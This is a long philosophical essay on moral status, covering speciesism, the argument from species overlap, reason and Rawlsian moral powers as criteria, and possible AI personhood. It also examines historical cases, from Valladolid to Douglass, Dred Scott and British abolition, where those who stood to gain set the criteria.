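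McMahan's main point is that a special relationship strengthens our reasons to help someone without weakening our reasons not to harm everyone else. A father has much more reason to save his own child than a stranger, but his reason not to kill the stranger is almost as strong as his reason not to kill his child. So even if sharing a species is a significant relationship, it may give us more reason to rescue a human than a pig, but it doesn't weaken our reason not to torment the pig. McMahan adds that some relationships justify much more partiality than others. He thinks parenthood is among those that justify the most, and sharing a species, like sharing a race, is among those that justify the least.

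Williams would probably have distrusted McMahan's ranking of relationships by their "objective moral significance". But the point about harm doesn't depend on that ranking, because loving parents already believe that their love doesn't entitle them to hurt other people's children. Grau's claim also survives the objection, since he says only that being human can matter morally and leaves open when and how much.

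### Whether a criterion can be mistaken

Moral realists believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so they hold that a criterion of moral status could be wrong even if every human being accepted it. Savulescu takes this line when he says that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whether or not we disapprove of the pain. Realists would therefore reject a conclusion that may seem to follow if there is no standpoint outside the human one, namely that whatever criterion humans adopt must be correct because nothing could show otherwise.

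Williams denied that there are reasons of this kind. He thought a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what already motivates him, could lead him to do it. Savulescu objects that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care. Grau replies that Williams counted loyalties, projects and emotional dispositions among a person's motivations, and allowed imagination to change them, so many uncaring parents would have a reason they hadn't yet noticed. But a parent whom no amount of deliberation could persuade to care would still have no reason to, which realists find unacceptable. In the interview *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Walker and Singer discuss Derek Parfit's stronger claim that without objective moral truths we would have no reasons for doing anything.

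Realism wouldn't settle the dispute about humans, however. As Grau points out, if there are objective reasons, one of them might be a reason for humans to care specially about humans. We would also have to find out which reasons there are by using our own moral judgement, which the critics distrust.

Constructivists hold that a moral principle is correct if a suitable procedure would produce it. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test is roughly whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle. A whole society could then be mistaken about a criterion, because the people the criterion excluded could reasonably reject it even if nobody asked them. But someone has to decide who takes part before the procedure begins. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* quotes Scanlon as saying that being "of human born" is a strong reason for giving a being the same status as other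 humans. He says this is no prejudice, since our relation to such beings gives us reason to justify our actions to them. He may be right, but a procedure that admits beings because they are human can't also test whether being human is the right condition for admission.

Williams's own answer is that people can criticize their values from within. In the lecture's abstract, which Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013) reprints, he says that the only way forward is "to argue out from what we care about" and consider who might belong with "us". People can find that a criterion rests on a falsehood or conflicts with something else they value. Someone who prides himself on being humane, and then learns how his eggs are produced, has a reason to reconsider that comes from his own values rather than from a cosmic source. Honesty doesn't need a cosmic source either. According to the Stanford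 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he argued that every human society has to value truth, along with accuracy and sincerity.

So a criterion can be wrong even on Williams's view. But this sort of criticism would not apply to a society that didn't care about animals, had no false beliefs about them and had no other values that conflicted with its indifference. It can also be hard to tell which of two conflicting beliefs to give up. Williams thinks there is something crazy about trying to stop animals from harming one another, and treats this as evidence against theories that seem to require it. McMahan, by contrast, is inclined to accept the "heretical conclusion" that we have reason to want carnivorous species to die out, in a newspaper essay that Grau quotes.

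### Acceptance that power produces

In his political writings, Williams adds a test for justifications of power. People who hold power over others usually have a story about why they should hold it, and they like to point out that the others accept the story. Williams says this acceptance doesn't count if the power itself produced it. Masters who raise a girl to think she is worthless can't cite her agreement as evidence that they treat her properly. A note in *The Human Prejudice* refers to a related test of his in connection with the justifications that racists and sexists gave.

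Taken literally, the principle doesn't apply to animals. A hen has never accepted any account of why people may cage her, so there is no acceptance to discount. Williams stresses that animals can't ask for justifications or understand them. Oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, but animals never will, and humans "will always act as their trustees".

The principle only rules out coerced agreement as evidence that a practice is justified. People who cage hens don't pass the test just because they have no agreement to rule out. If a slave's coerced agreement doesn't justify slavery, a hen's silence can hardly justify caging it. Babies can't accept or refuse anything either, and nobody infers that adults may do what they like with them.

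The principle doesn't straightforwardly rule out humans' acceptance of justifications for using animals. Human power over hens hasn't coerced the people who eat eggs into believing anything. Those people benefit from the arrangement, which is a different reason for doubt. Williams's word "trustee" suggests how to extend the principle to cover that reason. If a man who manages an orphan's money concludes that he is entitled to spend it on himself, the agreement of other trustees in his position won't reassure anyone. We would ask whether he would still think so if he had nothing to gain. Williams didn't extend the principle in this way, and the question tests only the trustee's good faith, so a trustee who passed could still be wrong about what a hen needs.

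## Reason, language and moral agency as criteria, and the humans who lack them

Williams refused to look for an ability that would explain why humans count for more, but most defenders of a special human status do look for one, and they usually settle on reason, language or moral agency. Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, calls this an indirect defence of speciesism, because it appeals to something associated with being human rather than to being human itself. He thinks the defence is attractive mainly because mental abilities seem much more likely to matter morally than biological classification. Its main difficulty is that some humans lack these abilities.

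### Why the abilities might matter

The American philosopher Bonnie Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, defends an appeal to abilities against Singer. She agrees with him that every creature's suffering counts for something, and that a cat's lack of rationality is irrelevant to whether we should pull its tail. But she denies that the cat's pain must count as much as similar pain in a human. She says we would admire a Catholic charity that fed all hungry children, first come, first served, but feel quite differently about one that applied the same policy to children and dogs. She doesn't think this is mere fondness for our own kind, because she might love her dog far more than a strange child and still feel obliged to feed the child first.

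Steinbock accepts that such feelings can mislead, as when Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping a slave escape, so she looks for reasons behind them. Her first is that we hold humans responsible for what they do, which is a way of respecting them. Her second is that humans can reciprocate. They can help someone simply because they recognise that pain is bad no matter who suffers it, whereas nobody can persuade the rats that invade a house and bite the children that they are acting unjustly. Her third is that humans want to pursue their own purposes, so even a well-treated slave suffers an affront that a horse does not.

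Singer can accept the point about slaves, because it concerns an interest that humans have and horses lack. The point about rats explains why we have to use force against them, but it is less clear why their pain should count for less. We can't reason with a delirious man who attacks us either, but his pain matters as much as it did before he fell ill.

Language belongs with reason and moral agency because people use it to justify themselves to one another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, draw on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who held that two "moral powers" make someone a full member of society. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which lets a person offer others fair terms and keep to them. The other is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. Someone with no sense of justice couldn't justify her actions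 to others, and others would have nothing to justify to someone with no aims, because she would have none they could obstruct. These powers explain better than cleverness does why rational agents might have a special standing. But Rawls was describing who is a party to justice, and he thought we owe animals compassion on other grounds.

### Three claims and an awkward fact

Many people accept all of the following:

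1. All human beings have full moral status.
2. No other animals have it.
3. A being's moral status depends on its own capacities.

These claims conflict because of species overlap. Some humans lack the capacities said to distinguish humans, while some animals have them to an equal or greater degree. In 2002 Harlan Miller proposed replacing the argument's older name, "the argument from marginal cases", which implies that some people are marginal.

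Consider a newborn baby, a woman of thirty who has had a severe cognitive disability since before birth, and an adult chimpanzee. The woman knows her parents, laughs at music and fears dogs, but she has never been able to talk or make plans and never will be. Suppose the chimpanzee at least matches her in every ability mentioned by those who defend reason as a criterion for moral status.

No standard of present ability includes both humans and excludes the chimpanzee. If full status requires moral responsibility, none of the three has full status. If it requires only sentience, all three have it, and so does a hen. A standard in between, such as tool use, would include the chimpanzee but exclude the baby.

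We could count the capacity to develop reason as well as reason itself. This would include the baby but not the woman. Feinberg objected that a potential president has no claim to command the army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a partial answer. Potential does sometimes affect what we owe people, since we give scholarships to promising young musicians and would wrong children if we didn't prepare them to vote. But a baby with a fatal illness may not live long enough to develop reason, and hardly anyone thinks this would make killing him less serious.

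Steinbock says of the morally relevant abilities that "all human beings possess them to some measure". This is false of the baby and the woman, unless possessing an ability means something other than being able to use it. Anyone who wants to keep the first two claims needs a different basis for moral status.

Some critics think that comparing disabled people with animals shows a misunderstanding of human dignity. The comparison can be insulting, but saying that two beings have similar abilities ranks them only if we also assume that status depends on ability, so the critics' objection is really to that assumption. The argument also doesn't imply that we should treat anyone worse. Singer uses it to argue for treating animals better.

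### Belonging to a rational kind

Carl Cohen, an American philosopher who defended experiments on animals in 1986, and the legal philosopher John Finnis both base moral status on the kind of being someone is. On this view, a woman who can't reason still has full status because she belongs to a rational kind. A supporter could say that something prevented her nature from developing, just as a dog born with three legs still belongs to a four-legged kind. The view would also protect a severely disabled member of a rational Martian species, so it needn't favour humans as such.

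The strongest objection is that the woman would get her status from abilities that only other people have. Belonging to a species depends on things like descent and DNA. If someone can belong without having any of the features that make the species morally important, it is hard to see why belonging should matter.

McMahan's superchimps, the chimpanzees with a child's mental abilities, strengthen this objection. If they came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, rationality would become normal for the species, and every ordinary chimpanzee would rise in status although nothing about it had changed. If the superchimps instead became a separate species, a disabled superchimp would have a much higher status than an ordinary chimpanzee with the same mind.

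A supporter can reply that a being's nature isn't a matter of statistics, so the number of superchimps would not change an ordinary chimpanzee's nature. This answers the superchimp case but makes natures very hard to investigate. Jaquet complains that it is unclear how to even start assessing Cohen's claim that all and only humans have a rational essence. He also retells a thought experiment by the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which a man holds hands with his father, who holds hands with his own father, and so on back to the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. If a rational essence is all or nothing, some child in that line had one and his father did not, although the two were as alike as fathers and sons usually are.

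### What someone could have been

Kagan suggested in 2016 that what matters may be whether someone could have been a person, meaning a rational and self-aware being, a view he called modal personism. A woman with a cognitive disability caused by a gene would have been an ordinary adult if that gene had worked differently, but no change that small would have made a chimpanzee a person. Hopster writes in *The Speciesism Debate* (2019) that Kagan takes personism seriously without wholeheartedly endorsing it.

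The view fits how most of us think about the woman, since we regard her condition as a misfortune but don't regard the chimpanzee's as one. But a misfortune can be a reason to help someone without raising her moral status. We also don't generally owe people what we would have owed them if their lives had gone differently. If a potential president can't command the army, a man who merely could have been president has even less claim to command it.

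It is also unclear how remote the possibility of personhood can be and still count. If scientists developed a simple treatment that gave young chimpanzees the minds of children, it would become true that many untreated chimpanzees could easily have been persons. The research would then have raised their status without affecting them in any other way.

### Somebody's child

Eva Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. Her criterion covers the baby and the woman directly, regardless of what they can do or might have done.

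The usual objection to basing moral status on relationships is that a relationship gives reasons only to the people in it, whereas moral status is supposed to give everyone a reason. The same objection applies when the relationship is belonging to the same species. If our reason not to kill human babies were that they are fellow humans, we would have no such reason to spare the baby of an intelligent alien.

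Kittay's view has a better reply than the species version does. A stranger can see that the woman is somebody's daughter, and he might have reason to respect that. But the chimpanzee is somebody's child too, and its mother probably carried it for years. To exclude it, we would have to say that only the children of moral agents count, and then the woman's status would depend on her parents' abilities.

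Steinbock also turned to relationships when she considered severely disabled people. In her 1978 article, she appealed to a special obligation to care for members of our own species who depend on us. By 1992, she held that being someone's child can raise a being's status but isn't its whole basis. This view is easier to defend, because even a being with no family would have some status. But the woman's full protection still depends on a relationship, and many people would say that wronging her would be just as serious without it.

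### Accepting unequal status

McMahan gives up the first claim. He thinks that all sentient beings have some moral status, but that persons have a higher status because of capacities such as self-awareness. In his view, killing a person is wrong even when it would produce somewhat more good overall. Whether it is wrong to kill a being of lower status can depend simply on what is best overall, provided that the being's own good is counted.

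On this view, the woman and the chimpanzee have similar status, and so does the baby, although there are other strong reasons not to kill babies, such as the grief of their parents. McMahan's position is consistent, and he doesn't have to invent a hidden property to reach the answer he wants. But it implies that the strict rule against sacrificing one person for the benefit of others doesn't protect the woman for her own sake. Many people are more confident that the rule protects her for her own sake than that status depends on individual capacities, and they can reasonably treat that confidence as evidence against the third claim.

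We could instead give up the second claim and extend strong protection to the chimpanzee, as the American philosopher Tom Regan did for many animals. We can't tell from the three claims alone which one to give up. But the people choosing have an interest in the choice, because those who lose out would mostly be disabled people and infants if we gave up the first claim, and everyone who benefits from using animals if we gave up the second.

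### Whether reason is what people go by

The argument from species overlap works against only one proposed ability at a time, and it fails against a property that nobody can observe. Jaquet therefore adds an argument meant to defeat every indirect defence at once. He holds that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that same feature. Being rational is different from being human, so rationality can't justify discriminating on the basis of species.

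Jaquet illustrates this with a planet where all the bald aliens are miserable and all the hairy ones are happy. Rick, who is bald, gives priority to bald aliens because he believes we should help the unhappy first. Jaquet says Rick isn't a racist, since he is moved by their unhappiness. But another alien who favours the bald because they are bald can't justify himself by pointing out that they are also unhappy.

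One might reply that species is just a convenient sign of reason. We often use such signs, as when someone avoids eating fish because they have central nervous systems and are therefore probably sentient. Jaquet answers that a person who uses a sign in this way is responding to what it indicates, and will stop using it when it is no longer reliable. If a parasite made the hairy aliens miserable too, Rick would stop favouring the bald ones.

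Most people who say that reason is what makes humans special would still grant a woman full moral status after learning that she can't reason. This suggests that they judge her moral status by something else, perhaps simply that she is human.

A bad basis for a decision doesn't make the decision wrong. If a magistrate acquits an innocent man because she likes his face, she has judged badly, but he should still go free. Jaquet concedes that his argument is "toothless" against someone who starts discriminating by rational essence, or by what beings could have been, and goes on treating animals as before. He argues, however, that our feeling that humans matter more is a response to species, so if species is morally irrelevant, the feeling is unreliable and can't support a theory about essences. But Williams would reject the assumption that species is irrelevant.

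Kagan argues that Singer also relies on intuition when he draws the line at sentience, so people who draw it at humanity are no worse off. Hopster replies that speciesist intuitions deserve less trust because they benefit the people who have them. That seems right for the intuition that a chimpanzee's claims are weak, but much less convincing for the intuition that the woman's claims are strong, since most of us gain nothing from it and caring for her may be expensive.

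### Beings above us

If humans have higher moral status than other animals because of their greater abilities, beings with still greater abilities might have higher status than humans. This depends partly on whether status works as a scale or a threshold. On a scale, status always rises with the relevant ability, so cleverer people would have a stronger right not to be killed, which almost nobody accepts. On a threshold view, everyone with enough of the ability has the same status. Rawls compared this to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre.

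Singer argued that since we reject a hierarchy of intelligence among humans, we should not use intelligence to rank humans above animals. Steinbock replies that reaching a threshold of intelligence can matter even if differences above it do not. Her reply is consistent, but it needs explaining. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a being that manages to set only a few goals in its whole life, choosing between two or three simple alternatives. If setting goals is so important, why should that being have exactly the same status as someone who sets thousands? A being just below the threshold, which has wants but can't quite judge anything to be worthwhile, may differ from it only slightly.

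In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered the position "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", on which we may sacrifice animals for a greater benefit but may not sacrifice people for one. He then asked whether there could be superior beings who stood to us as we stand to animals and could sacrifice us for their own greater benefit.

Philosophers have returned to this question in discussing whether technology could produce humans with far greater mental abilities. Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that such people would not have a higher moral status, because personhood is a threshold that ordinary humans have already crossed. McMahan took the possibility of a higher status more seriously. A threshold at our level doesn't rule out a higher one, and it is a little suspicious that humans have drawn thresholds only below themselves.

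Buchanan's side can appeal to mutual justification. A being either can take part in giving and weighing reasons or it can't, and a superior being would still owe an explanation to anyone who could ask for one. It would be wrong for such a being to sacrifice us merely because it reasoned better. This is probably the best protection that a criterion based on reason can offer us, but it depends on an ability that the baby and the woman don't have.

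Braus (2025), in *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*, takes a consequentialist view that bases moral status on both a being's capacity to suffer and how reliably it reduces suffering. He argues that humans as a species rank above other animals because their instinct for compassion extends far beyond relatives and companions, whereas other animals very rarely help strangers. "Angels" who could suffer as much as we can but helped much more reliably would outrank humans. Individual humans can also lose status. Braus thinks a guide dog outranks a violent psychopath, and that someone who causes enough suffering can have negative status.

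Braus's case for human priority conflicts with his own criterion. He says a being should be judged by its overall effect on suffering, but he ranks the human species by its instinct. Humans slaughter billions of farm animals every year, and Braus says that people who knowingly support factory farming lose status. It is far from obvious that humanity would rank highest if judged by its effects.

Braus also treats usefulness as moral status. We might save a doctor first from a sinking ship because she can treat the other survivors, but the farmer beside her matters just as much for his own sake. Braus gives the woman with the cognitive disability a higher status than animals because her family and other compassionate people would suffer otherwise. That is a reason to protect her for their sake, and it would not apply if nobody cared what happened to her.

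In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither of Rawls's two moral powers requires feeling, so a future AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person in his political sense. They don't think any present system has these powers. But if one did, and had done its share of society's work on fair terms, they think it would be indefensible to deny it any share of the benefits because it lacked experiences.

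They also object to adding sentience as a further condition. Suppose a system with both moral powers had no feelings, and then became as sentient as a shrimp. It would go from the standing of a chair to being our equal, which they find wildly disproportionate to the change. This objection isn't decisive, because a small change can complete a set of requirements, as the last signature does on a contract. They have a stronger argument against making status rise with the degree of sentience. A person who felt pleasure and pain only faintly would then have less standing than the rest of us, and a machine that felt more than we do would outrank us.

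Their argument shows that a criterion based on agency can fail to cover the beings people most want it to protect. Rawls required only the capacity for the moral powers, not its exercise, so he could include a baby who would develop them. He postponed full discussion of people who lack the capacity, and Kittay and others have found his treatment of them inadequate. A machine that had never felt anything could therefore meet his condition for full membership of society, while the woman who laughs at music would need another basis for hers.

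## Conquest and slavery: criteria set by those who stood to gain

Philosophers who make reason the criterion of moral status mostly worry about infants and disabled people, whom they would rather not exclude. Conquerors and slaveholders have applied the same criterion to whole peoples whose land or labour they wanted. Critics of human exceptionalism point to this history as evidence that the powerful decide who counts, and decide in their own favour. Five questions help to check that claim against a particular case:

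1. Who judged?
2. What did they stand to gain?
3. Which criterion did they use?
4. How did they handle contrary evidence?
5. What, if anything, changed the verdict?

How a judge handles contrary evidence is usually the most revealing. Someone who profits from a verdict can still be right, but we have good reason to distrust his verdict if nothing the other side does could count against it.

### Natural slaves

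In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle answers people who said that slavery rests only on law and force. He claims that some people are slaves by nature. In his view, a natural slave can follow someone else's reasoning but can't deliberate for himself, so he is better off with a master who does it for him. Aristotle still counts such a person as human, since he defines a natural slave as a human being who belongs to someone else.

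Aristotle offered no reliable way to recognise a natural slave. He admitted that nature often gives slaves the bodies of free men, and that some people were slaves only because they had lost a war. But he also quoted with approval the poets' view that Greeks should rule barbarians, whom Athenians already thought of as typical slaves. His theory therefore condemned some actual slavery without threatening the institution. Later in the *Politics* he recommends offering slaves their freedom as a reward, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that slavery is good for natural slaves.

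### The Valladolid debate

In April 1550 Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, halted Spanish conquests in the Americas while a panel considered whether they were just. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, more than a dozen theologians, officials and administrators met in Valladolid that August to hear the humanist scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda and the Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas. Both men wanted the Indians to become Christians, but they disagreed about whether Spain could use war and subjugation to convert them.

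The panel included members of the Council of Castile and the Council of the Indies, as EHNE notes, so royal officials were judging the king's conquests. No Indian took part. Many colonists held *encomiendas*, grants of the labour or tribute of a certain number of Indians. The New Laws of 1542 had declared the Indians free, banned their enslavement and tried to phase out the encomienda. Colonists in Peru responded by rebelling and killing the viceroy. The Crown needed American silver, but it didn't want the colonists to become a hereditary nobility an ocean away.

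Sepúlveda had translated the *Politics* and had never been to America. In the 1540s he wrote *On the Just Causes for War against the Indians*, a dialogue that praises the Spanish for their humanity, their gentleness in victory and their freedom from greed. It then compares them with the Indians, who are described in the English translation as "half-men" with barely "the vestiges of humanity". The Latin word translated as "half-men" is *homunculi*, or "little men".

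Sepúlveda's argument requires that the Indians were human, since he wanted to convert them, which would make no sense for beasts. He claimed that they had too little reason to govern themselves, so wiser people were entitled to rule them for their own good and to use force if they refused. He also argued that war would punish idolatry, save the victims of human sacrifice and make preaching easier. Flatly denying that the Indians were human would also have been awkward for a Catholic, because Pope Paul III had already condemned the portrayal of them as "dumb brutes created for our service" in 1537, according to Epic World History's *Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda* (2012).

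The most obvious evidence against Sepúlveda was Mexico, where the Spanish had found large cities, organised trade and kings who did not simply inherit their thrones. He accepted all this, but replied that it showed only that the Indians weren't bears or monkeys with no reason at all. He dismissed their craftsmanship too, arguing that bees and spiders make things no human can copy. He never explained what an Indian city would have needed to show that its builders were fit to govern themselves.

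Las Casas had held an encomienda and given it up. He argued that the Spanish had misapplied Aristotle. Shilliam explains in *The Valladolid Debate* that Las Casas pointed out that "barbarian" has several meanings, and that some barbarians have reason but haven't heard of Christ. He thought the Indians had virtues that the conquistadors lacked, and that in some respects they might surpass the ancient Greeks and Romans. He allowed that people without reason exist, but thought they must be rare everywhere, because God would not have made such a mistake with an entire continent. He answered the argument about human sacrifice by saying that a war would kill far more innocent people than it saved.

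In this reply, Las Casas accepted natural slavery as a category and denied only that anyone had found a nation of natural slaves. Early in his career, he had also recommended that the colonies import African slaves to spare the Indians. For years he opposed enslaving Indians while supporting the enslavement of Africans, though he later repented bitterly.

The panel never reached a formal decision. Hernandez reports that both men claimed to have won and that no records support either claim. Las Casas kept Sepúlveda's dialogue from being published, according to Alvira and Cruz Prados, and the debate strengthened the movement to reform the encomienda. The colonists sided with Sepúlveda. The historian Lewis Hanke found that in 1554 the town council of Mexico City voted to send him jewels and clothing worth two hundred pesos, partly to encourage him in future. In 1573 the Crown issued new rules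 for expeditions, requiring officials to write "pacification" instead of "conquest".

The colonists' interests explain their gratitude quite well, but not why King Charles stopped profitable wars to let Las Casas denounce them. Alvira and Cruz Prados consider this effort to hold the nation's own enterprise to law and morality perhaps the most distinctive feature of Spanish colonisation. The Crown's wish to control the colonists explains some of it, but Charles also seems to have had real scruples, which were enough to get Las Casas a hearing but not to end Spanish rule.

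### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

Sepúlveda thought he had to show that the Indians were deficient in reason. Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that even reason wouldn't guarantee a claim to justice. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They couldn't own anything, since they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it.

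This follows from Hume's theory that people adopt rules of justice because the rules are useful to them. We both gain from a rule against taking property if each of us can take the other's, but I gain nothing from it if you can never threaten me. Hume says this is plainly our situation with regard to animals. He adds that the superiority of Europeans over Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" toward them as toward animals, and led Europeans to abandon justice and even humanity.

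Hume's words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that he thought the Europeans were mistaken. But on his theory, their mistake about justice was to underestimate how much trouble the Indians could cause. If the Indians really had been helpless, the conquerors' only fault would have been a lack of kindness. Most of us think the opposite, that attacking people is worse when they can't defend themselves. A defender of Hume could reply that he is explaining how the practice of justice arises, and that humanity is an important virtue in his ethics. Still, his theory leaves helpless rational beings dependent on other people's kindness, much as a slave depends on having a good master.

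Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791, defeated the army that Napoleon sent to restore slavery, and founded Haiti in 1804. The more natural view is that the French had owed them justice all along and the revolt made this impossible to ignore, whereas Hume's theory, taken literally, implies that the obligation began when the enslaved became dangerous. Hume's remark is more convincing as an explanation of how the strong get away with criteria that suit them, since victims who can't retaliate can't make anyone reconsider.

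Hume accepted such criteria himself. The online anthology Theories of Race quotes a footnote in which he suspects "all the other species of men" of being naturally inferior to whites. He later revised the note to apply only to Black people.

### The American School and Frederick Douglass

In the 1840s and 1850s, a group of researchers in the United States held that each human race had a separate origin and was a distinct species, and they tried to prove it scientifically. Historians call them the American School of Ethnology. Samuel George Morton, a physician in Philadelphia, collected and measured skulls. Josiah Nott was a surgeon in Alabama who owned slaves, George Gliddon was an English-born writer on ancient Egypt, and Louis Agassiz was a Swiss naturalist at Harvard. Nott and Gliddon's *Types of Mankind* also claimed that Black people were permanently inferior. It sold out as soon as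 it appeared in April 1854.

Three months later Frederick Douglass replied to them in a speech at Western Reserve College in Ohio, *The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered*. Douglass had escaped from slavery sixteen years earlier. No Black person had been the main speaker at a major American university's graduation before. The college's president, trustees and faculty tried to get the students to withdraw the invitation, but Douglass spoke, and nearly three thousand people came.

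Douglass began with an editorial in the *Richmond Examiner*, a Virginia newspaper. The editorial conceded that if Black people had the same right to liberty as white people, enslaving them would be the greatest of wrongs, but it denied that they had this right, on the ground that a Black man "is not a man". A great deal of money therefore depended on a question that scientists claimed they could answer. Douglass said that ninety-nine out of a hundred American defenders of separate origins also believed that white people were entitled to enslave Africans.

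That figure was rhetorical, and many defenders of slavery rejected separate origins because the Bible traces everyone to Adam. John Bachman, a minister and naturalist in Charleston, defended both slavery and the unity of the human species. Slaveholders didn't need the American School, because they could choose a religious justification instead of a scientific one. This fits Douglass's remark that pride and selfishness "never want for a theory to justify them".

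Douglass also objected that slaveholders cited the effects of slavery in its defence. They kept people ignorant and poor, then pointed to the ignorance and poverty as proof that these people were fit only to be slaves. To show what poverty can do, he described addressing more than five thousand poor people in Ireland. Their shuffling walk and vacant expressions reminded him of the plantation, whereas he thought educated Irish people were as handsome as any in the world. He admitted that the Irish example didn't prove that all races had a common origin. But it undermined the slaveholders' evidence, whatever their motives, because a trait that slavery produces can't show that its victims were naturally suited to slavery.

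Douglass also challenged the scientists' credibility, arguing that an author's credit should be as open to question as a witness's. His example was Morton, who couldn't deny that ancient Egypt was highly civilised or that it was in Africa, and so argued that the Egyptians were entirely distinct from Black people. Yet Morton described them as brown, with rather thick lips and curly black hair, and allowed that their descendants, the Copts, might have some mixture of "perhaps even negro blood". Douglass thought the word "even" revealed Morton's bias.

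Douglass noticed the same habit outside science. When white Americans met an intelligent Black man, they assumed his intelligence came from white ancestors. This ruled out contrary evidence, as Sepúlveda's treatment of Mexico had, by crediting every success to someone else. Ethnologists also illustrated their books with the finest European faces and the most distorted African ones. Another author, Charles Hamilton Smith, had claimed that the "woolly haired races" had never framed a grammatical language. Douglass responded by holding up a printed grammar of Mpongwe, a language spoken around the Gaboon River in West Africa.

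A biased witness may be telling the truth, and the usual remedy in court is to examine his testimony more closely. Douglass did this with Morton's claims, but he had lapses of his own, including a false claim that was as convenient for him as Morton's account of the Egyptians was for Morton. Douglass said that people always inherit their intellect from their mothers, which would mean that people with Black mothers and white fathers owed their abilities to their mothers.

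He raised the question of his own interest himself, granting that when a man of "lowly condition" argues for the unity of mankind, people may suspect him of believing what he wishes were true, "and so, indeed, it may be". He answered that pride of race and position on the other side more than outweighed this. He didn't claim to be neutral and didn't need to, because when both sides have a stake, neither can win by pointing to the other's, and both have to return to the evidence. Until then, most of the people whose opinions carried authority had shared the interest in defending their race and position.

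The American School used science to exclude Black people from full humanity, and Douglass replied by drawing the boundary between humans and animals as sharply as he could. He said humans are the only animals that laugh, and that their speech, reason and hopes separate them from the "brute creation" forever. He scorned the idea of a sliding scale with the orangutan at one end and angels at the other. Theories of Race's *Frederick Douglass* notes that he argued for an absolute distinction between humans and other primates. Human exceptionalism was useful to him because his opponents wanted to rank humans by degrees, and a single line with every human on the same side left no room for that, though whether such a line protects people in general is a separate question. The line also let him refuse an unfair test. He said Black people shouldn't have to match the statesman Daniel Webster in logic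 to count as men, since very few white people could.

Near the end, Douglass supposed that he might be wrong and that scientists might prove that the races had separate origins. He answered that this would change nothing, because human rights rest on a common nature, shown by the wants all people share. This is his strongest argument, since it takes the decision away from the experts he distrusted. Animals share some of those wants too, but Douglass did not extend the argument to them, and he reminded his audience that men are "more than sparrows".

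Charles Darwin's theory of common descent, published in 1859, eventually made separate creation untenable, but many scientists went on to defend the ranking of races in evolutionary terms.

### Dred Scott

Dred Scott was an enslaved man who sued for his freedom because his owner, an army surgeon, had taken him to live in places where slavery was illegal. The United States Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857). Five of the nine judges came from slave states. Chief Justice Roger Taney belonged to a Maryland slaveholding family but had freed his own slaves decades earlier, so he had little money at stake, but he shared the interests of his class and region.

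Taney presented his conclusion as a historical finding and didn't rely on Morton's skulls. He asked whether the people who adopted the Constitution had regarded Black people as possible citizens, and held that they hadn't. In their day, he wrote, white people thought Black people had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". He said that it wasn't the Court's job to decide whether this opinion was just. He was therefore enforcing a criterion that an earlier group of interested judges had set, while declining responsibility for it.

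The Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal, and Taney agreed that the words seem to cover the whole human family. But he argued that the signers couldn't have meant that, because they were honourable men and their conduct would have flagrantly contradicted their principles. He was treating the fact that the signers kept slaves as evidence that they were entitled to keep them. Justice Benjamin Curtis replied in dissent that free Black men could vote in five states when the Constitution was adopted, so some of them were among the people who adopted it.

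It took the Civil War and two constitutional amendments, not new evidence, to reverse the ruling. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, made nearly everyone born in the United States a citizen. As a criterion, birth has the advantage of leaving officials very little to judge.

### British abolition

Powerful groups have not always drawn the line of moral status in their own favour. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies were producing more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament still banned the British slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to free the slaves in Britain's colonies. For decades the navy also tried to stop other countries' slave ships.

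The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives and an average of 1.78 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867 in its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. They call it the most expensive international moral action in modern history. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996.

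Spending on the naval, diplomatic and legal campaign makes up only 0.05 percentage points of the 1.78 per cent. The largest items are the lost slave trade, at 0.55, and reduced exports to the British West Indies, at 0.54. Higher sugar prices add 0.24, and lost business carrying sugar adds 0.23. The total depends heavily on what British merchants would have earned if the trade had continued, and on how well they could use their ships and money elsewhere. The items in the table add up to 1.95, not 1.78, perhaps because some overlap.

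Other writers tend to repeat the estimate without testing it. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) applies it to the forty-year campaign against the trade to Brazil, although Kaufmann and Pape calculated it for the whole Atlantic over sixty years. The article disagrees mainly about results, arguing that British force alone didn't end the Brazilian trade. Brazil had outlawed the trade in 1831 without effect, and suppressed it after 1850, when its government had become more capable and its leaders had their own reasons to act. Counts of the dead also differ, with History Reclaimed giving more than 2,000 naval casualties, nearly all from tropical disease, while Kaufmann and Pape also include soldiers and officials in West Africa.

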